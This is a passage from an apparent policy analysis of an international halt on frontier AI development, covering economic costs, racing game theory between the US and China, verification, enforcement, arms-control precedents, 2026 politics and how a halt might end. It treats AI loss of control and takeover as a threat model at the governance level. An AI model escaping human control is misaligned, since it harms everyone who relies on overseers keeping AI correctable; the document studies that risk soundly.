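At the other extreme, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates that an emergency shutdown after people have lost control of AI would cost $16.7 trillion, based on the fall in output during the first three years of the Great Depression. Its scenario includes decades of economic dislocation. The estimate is a poor guide to the cost of a halt that leaves existing AI running, but it gives some idea of what stopping too late could cost.

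Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) could be adapted to estimate the economic cost of a halt. It links computing power and algorithms to the share of work that AI can automate, and then to investment and growth. Users can change the assumptions and test policies in an online version. To model a halt, someone could hold the share of automatable work at today's level, let companies continue adopting existing AI models, and compare the result with uninterrupted progress. The result would depend heavily on how much work AI can already automate, which is as uncertain as in Acemoglu's calculation.

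Formal models of a pause do not estimate the value of the output that would be lost. Gan calculates the risk that a pause adds or removes, and *Agreements Have a Clock* considers how quickly a rival could catch up.

Growth forecasts give a rough upper limit on the economic loss from halting AI at today's models. Moll and Imas think 4–5% a year is a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and that 10% or more is extremely unlikely. Suppose growth would be 2% a year without stronger models and 4.5% with them. After a ten-year halt, the economy would be about 21% smaller than without the halt. If stronger models would have brought 10% growth, it would be 53% smaller. Both figures overstate the loss if today's models alone can raise growth above 2%.

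A more sceptical article, the Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), argues that AI mainly helps manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by "only 20 percent". Spread over ten years, that is an extra 1.8% a year, which would nearly double America's present growth rate. Even on this estimate, a halt that gave up most of the gain would lose a lot of output.

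The economist Justin Wolfers thinks the financial losses are bearable. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), he estimates that the AI investment equals only a year or two of economic growth. The estimate depends on what is counted. The $2.4 trillion of commitments alone is about 8% of a year's American output, or four years of growth at 2%, but much of it would pay for buildings and electricity that have other uses.

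He explains how to weigh such losses against lives in *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save around 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life, while the government usually values a life at about $10 million. At that value, reducing everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per American. That would justify a halt far costlier than the IMF's scenario, if the halt reduced the risk by that much. But the method applies equally to deaths that stronger AI might prevent. The $10 million figure also comes from decisions about very small risks, and people may not value a risk of extinction in proportion.

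### Permitted models can still do harm

If today's models stay available, people can also keep misusing them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework mainly prevents new training, and that controlling harmful inference would require more invasive measures. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have downloadable weights, and no treaty could reliably stop people from running those models.

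The permitted models would be considerably more dangerous now. Alexander reports that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, until the company added safeguards. Another Anthropic model, Mythos, remains closed to the public. He expects open-weight models to match both within 6 to 12 months, and their users could remove any safeguards. A halt might prevent this if it began before then and also stopped developers from distilling stronger models into open ones. A later halt would leave those abilities publicly available indefinitely.

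A halt would still help defenders somewhat. If attackers' models stopped improving, software companies could use the same models to find and fix old weaknesses without facing a stronger attacker every few months. A halt would help less against biological threats, because nobody can patch human bodies the way engineers patch software.

Companies can watch for misuse of models on their own servers, but only by reading what customers write. Months before a mass shooting that killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI banned the attacker's account for posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, and the company decided not to. Plan A would have consumer AI services store no conversations, which would protect customers' privacy but make such warnings harder to notice. Both effects would occur whether or not anyone stopped building stronger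 models.

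## Would governments agree to a halt and keep to it?

A government could decide that a halt would do more good than harm and still refuse to stop because it expected its rival to carry on. A simple game with made-up scores shows when that refusal makes sense.

### When is racing the better choice?

The United States and China each choose once between halting and racing. If both halt, each scores 0. A country that builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it gains 100, and the other country loses 100. A catastrophe costs each of them 1,000. If one country races alone, the chance of catastrophe is q. If both race, they take less care and the chance rises to 1.5q. Each is then equally likely to win, so the possible gain and the possible loss cancel out. The expected scores are:

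- racing alone: 100(1 − q) − 1,000q
- halting while the rival races: −100(1 − q) − 1,000q
- racing against a rival that also races: −1,500q

| Risk if one country races (q) | If the rival halts: halt / race | If the rival races: halt / race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 / 45 | −145 / −75 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 12% | 0 / −32 | −208 / −180 | Do what the rival does |
| 25% | 0 / −175 | −325 / −375 | Halt, whatever the rival does |

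At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and end up at −75, although both would get 0 if they halted. Between about 9% and 17%, each country prefers to do whatever the other does, so it will halt only if it trusts its rival to halt too. Above 17%, a country should halt even if its rival doesn't.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that support for a ban depends on what leaders believe about the risk. It says that people who expect countries to break a ban are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Leaders who understood that superintelligence was suicide, it argues, would want a treaty and help to enforce it. In the game, leaders wouldn't need to be that pessimistic, but both governments would have to be worried, because a country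 that puts the risk at 5% will race against one that puts it at 25%.

The result also depends on how bad losing is. Lawfare describes a race in which coming second could mean annihilation in a later war. If a government considers defeat as bad as the catastrophe, at −1,000, it should race when its rival does, unless catastrophe is certain.

Verification can keep both countries in an agreement even at 5%. A country that cheats scores 45 if it goes undetected and −75 if its rival finds out and resumes racing, so it loses on average by cheating once the chance of detection passes 37.5%. At 12%, neither country wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word, and inspections mainly reassure each country that the other is complying. A government should stay in the agreement as long as it thinks its rival is less than 53% likely to be secretly racing.

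A country with a lead is harder to hold to a deal. If the United States would win the race four times out of five, at 5% it expects a payoff of −19.5 from an open race and China expects −130.5, so China has much more to gain from a halt. The chance of detection needed to stop the United States from cheating rises to 70%, while 26% is enough for China.

### What race models and exercises found

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let each team choose how careful to be, instead of only whether to race. Safety runs from 0 to 1 and equals the chance that the winner's AI does no harm, but every precaution slows a team down. When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader chooses

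safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind losing to the other and 1 if losing is as bad as disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity, or doubling the lead, reduces it to 40%. Any more caution would tempt the second team to win by taking more risk.

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams and when they know more about each other's abilities. The second result doesn't necessarily count against inspections, because the teams in the model can't agree to stop and can use what they know only to judge how close the race is. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman consider agreements in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, the race is also dangerous enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust.

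Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recommends a policy that fits Armstrong's formula: tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, to give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. This is partly because companies and governments in a close race would feel pressure to skimp on safety. The paper also predicts that talks with China will go best when the American lead is large. The two-country game suggests a problem with this, because a larger lead gives China more reason to sign but the United States less. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

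Role-playing exercises give less clear-cut results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, in which players run governments and AI companies. International agreements came up repeatedly, and so did threats to their survival. Weak cybersecurity and sudden crises often changed the course of a game. These findings are based on facilitators' observations, and the players had nothing real at stake.

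### What could one country do alone?

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could make its own companies slow down today with almost no preparation. The simplest rule it proposes would make them use all their computing power to serve outside customers, so they would keep earning money but couldn't train anything. The team sees this rule as a stopgap because companies could still stockpile data for later training and their engineers could make inference cheaper.

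A longer-lasting version would reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Because safety and capability research overlap, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for research that helped its competitors. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise, a friendly customer could generate training data and sell it back to the company.

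Another option would let companies use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. That is three times the longest wait Amodei proposes. The rule would have the most effect if AI began to improve very quickly, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to oppose it.

Any of these rules would shrink the American lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on American companies would probably use up only part of it. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. Chinese companies learn from American models, methods and leaks, so they would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down.

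A rough calculation suggests that the stricter rules could endanger the lead over China. If a company now uses half its chips to develop new models, and computing power for training normally grows fivefold a year, cutting that share to 30% would set the company back about four months. Under the 70/25 rule, the AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the chips, making 10% in total. That fivefold cut would set the company back a year, and China is only six to seven months behind. Whether the lead survived would depend on how much Chinese companies slowed down when they had less to copy, and on how short of chips they remained.

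The Institute for Progress (IFP) isn't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, so it recommends preparing first. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that would have few downsides even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless, and that wouldn't handicap careful companies or create a regulator that is easy to abuse. These range from verification technology and diplomacy to extending the American lead over China. Fist and colleagues also want companies to publish more about how AI progress happens, and Congress to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including one with a model that only their own staff use.

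This would help a government notice that it needed to stop a training run, but would not itself stop one. Fist and colleagues propose that crossing a danger threshold should trigger incentives for companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading existing AI.

### What would happen to a country that refused or cheated?

Scher and colleagues would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for countries outside the agreement. Diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions would come next. If those failed, coalition members could use other means "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden work. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explicitly accepts military force, and even war if the offending country escalates. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

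Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would carry a greater risk of retaliation than bombing Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Military strikes would therefore work worst against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Against each other, they would have to rely mainly on sanctions, sabotage and the threat to start racing again.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. Under this arrangement, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to spy on the project, then damage it with cyberattacks, and as a last resort strike its data centres. This is much easier to adopt than a halt because no state has to sign an agreement or admit inspectors. But each government must guess how advanced its rival's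 project is and decide for itself when it has gone too far. A treaty with a compute threshold sets that limit in advance, and inspections give both sides a chance to resolve suspicions before anyone attacks.

The scores from the earlier game give an idea of the risk of war. Suppose that an attack is sure to stop the rival's project, costs the attacker 50 in retaliation, and has a chance w of starting a war that costs 1,000. A government that puts the AI risk at 5% can expect −75 by racing instead, so it should attack only if

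50 + 1,000w < 75

which means a chance of war below 2.5%. A government that puts the AI risk at 25% can expect nothing better than −325 from a rival that keeps racing, so it should accept a chance of war of up to 27.5%. The fear that would make governments keep a treaty would also make them readier to fight over a suspected breach, and a mistaken suspicion would be just as dangerous as a correct one.

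Attacks can also lead a government to pursue a project in secret. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and some historians think this strengthened Iraq's commitment to its secret enrichment programme.

### What verification did in two arms treaties

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Each gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and bases, and inspectors could arrive at short notice to check it. American inspectors also watched the gates of a Russian missile factory around the clock. Both sides promised not to hide their weapons from satellites. They met the limits on time in 2001, and the treaty ran its full term until 2009.

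The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave other countries no right to inspect the site. They could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too, an excuse that inspections of the United States might have removed.

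The treaties differed in more than verification. By 1991 both sides wanted to spend less on missiles, and missiles are also much easier to count than laboratory cultures. A halt on AI would have to cover activities similar to both. Large training runs resemble missiles because they need huge sites and depend on few suppliers, while research into better algorithms resembles biology because a small team can do it in an ordinary building.

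China has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons, so it and the US have no equivalent of the START treaties to build on. China does, however, admit international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could widen the range of agreements open to the two countries. The paper's twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers, a small sign that experts on both sides can discuss the subject.

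### Where governments and voters stood in December 2026

The United States and China did not agree to slow AI development when Presidents Trump and Xi met in September. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two presidents to gain time for work on controlling AI, but they agreed only to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account of the meeting says that AI "must be kept under human control". According to the American account, a further exchange on superintelligence would take place by November. These arrangements resemble Cold War hotlines more than arms control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that they include no verification or enforcement and wouldn't restrain either country's AI development.

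Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the planned US-China channel for AI incidents may be close to the most that relations between the two countries now allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, or they would have little to tell each other.

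The United States has no federal law obliging AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills to require this have stalled, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The voluntary White House accord commits its signatories to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to reporting them to a regulator. The main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

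China already regulates its AI companies more closely than the United States does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes compulsory registration and testing of models, which it says haven't dramatically slowed innovation. Delo adds that several Chinese agencies share responsibility for regulation, some without enough technical staff, and that officials have visited laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. China could therefore probably impose a halt more easily than the United States could, but it would be harder for outsiders to confirm that it had done so.

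Smaller countries have been more willing to endorse limits. In September, 22 of them, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre wants every country to shut AI companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. A group of rich countries could put real pressure on companies this way, but it couldn't stop a government from building AI for its own use.

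The Democrats' victory in the US midterms affects which bills Congress will debate more than which can become law, because Trump has two more years in office and overriding his veto takes two thirds of each chamber. A treaty also needs two thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if every senator is present. A president who wanted a halt could begin with an executive agreement, but the next president could easily cancel it.

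American voters are more worried about AI than their government is. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities in both main parties chose "too fast". But respondents weren't told what they would have to give up for a slowdown, and many of them worry about jobs or electricity rather than superintelligence. The poll shows that a slowdown would start with public sympathy, but not that voters would accept foreign inspectors or a fall in their pensions.

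### Is a pause "infeasible and undesirable"?

In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants global coordination, but NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports his warning that any agreement with authoritarian governments must address secret non-compliance.

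The concern about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one to a halt that includes China, because then nobody builds powerful AI first unless somebody cheats. The dispute is about verification, which Amodei's critics think he gives up on too soon. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by three of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, calls a global pause feasible and sustainable. AI Frontiers compares hiding a large training run from resident inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the control tower noticing. Both are more convincing about large runs than about small ones or new algorithms.

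Amodei's plan is for democracies to coordinate with each other first, then seek a deal with China as the last and hardest step. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that the effects of a biological weapon or a loss of control wouldn't stop at the coalition's borders, and that a coalition excluding much of the world will struggle to verify anything there.

Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely matters most, because if it is wrong, neither the benefits nor an early American lead would be worth much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will push competitors into a "race to the top" on safety. thezvi replies that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier, also pushes them to build superintelligence sooner, and that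 its safety standards are still far too low.

Other critics doubt that Amodei's own proposals would slow AI enough. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the proposals would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams (2026). Two AI Futures Project researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, warned that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval might only make companies look respectable while they carry on as before.

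Anthropic has made some sacrifices. Amodei says it delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who liked the essay, told readers to judge the company by its lobbying. He said the one federal bill it had supported did none of what Amodei now recommends. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, when Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower pace could suit a company in the lead. That is a good reason for governments to set the limits, but not a reason for or against a pause.

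### Who would hold the power during a halt?

A halt would give governments lists of every large stock of chips and every leading AI researcher. To prevent abuse, Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the monitoring to narrow purposes, making it transparent and having several countries control it. In a dictatorship, the treaty could still give the security services a pretext to watch scientists they already distrusted.

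The American and Chinese governments would also hold power over everyone else, because Scher and colleagues want few countries to have a say in changing the agreement, so that changes can be made quickly. A country such as India would give up building its own frontier AI under rules it hadn't written. The coalition could offer security and access to computing power in return, and India might accept, but it would then depend on two foreign governments for both.

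Some rules are easier for a government to abuse at home than others. The AI Futures Project notes that a fixed limit on research computing applies to every frontier company. A limit on estimated risk depends on judgement, so a president could press the assessors to find that a company he disliked was too dangerous. The cruder fixed limit may therefore be safer in a country whose government people don't trust, even if a well-run risk assessment would do more to prevent a catastrophe.

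### How would a halt end?

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

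The evidence would be hard to get, because during the halt nobody could build the systems that the methods are meant to control. Amodei writes in his September essay that slowing down in 2023 to study the models available then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good enough to learn from. But if researchers could have learned so little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn just as little about superintelligence from the models of 2026. At some point the experts would have to extrapolate, or governments would have to permit a somewhat stronger model and see whether the methods still worked.

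The draft treaty leaves these decisions to governments, so it could end in the same kind of deadlock as Plan A. A country that was falling behind economically might find the safety case convincing sooner. The outcome would then depend on the default when the United States and China disagree. If both must agree to end the halt, either can prolong it indefinitely, and the other may withdraw. Requiring both to renew it periodically would instead let either end it by doing nothing. If the halt came up for renewal every five years and each government independently had a 90% chance of agreeing each time, the chance of it lasting 25 years would be 0.81⁴, or about 43%, whether or not anyone had solved alignment by then.
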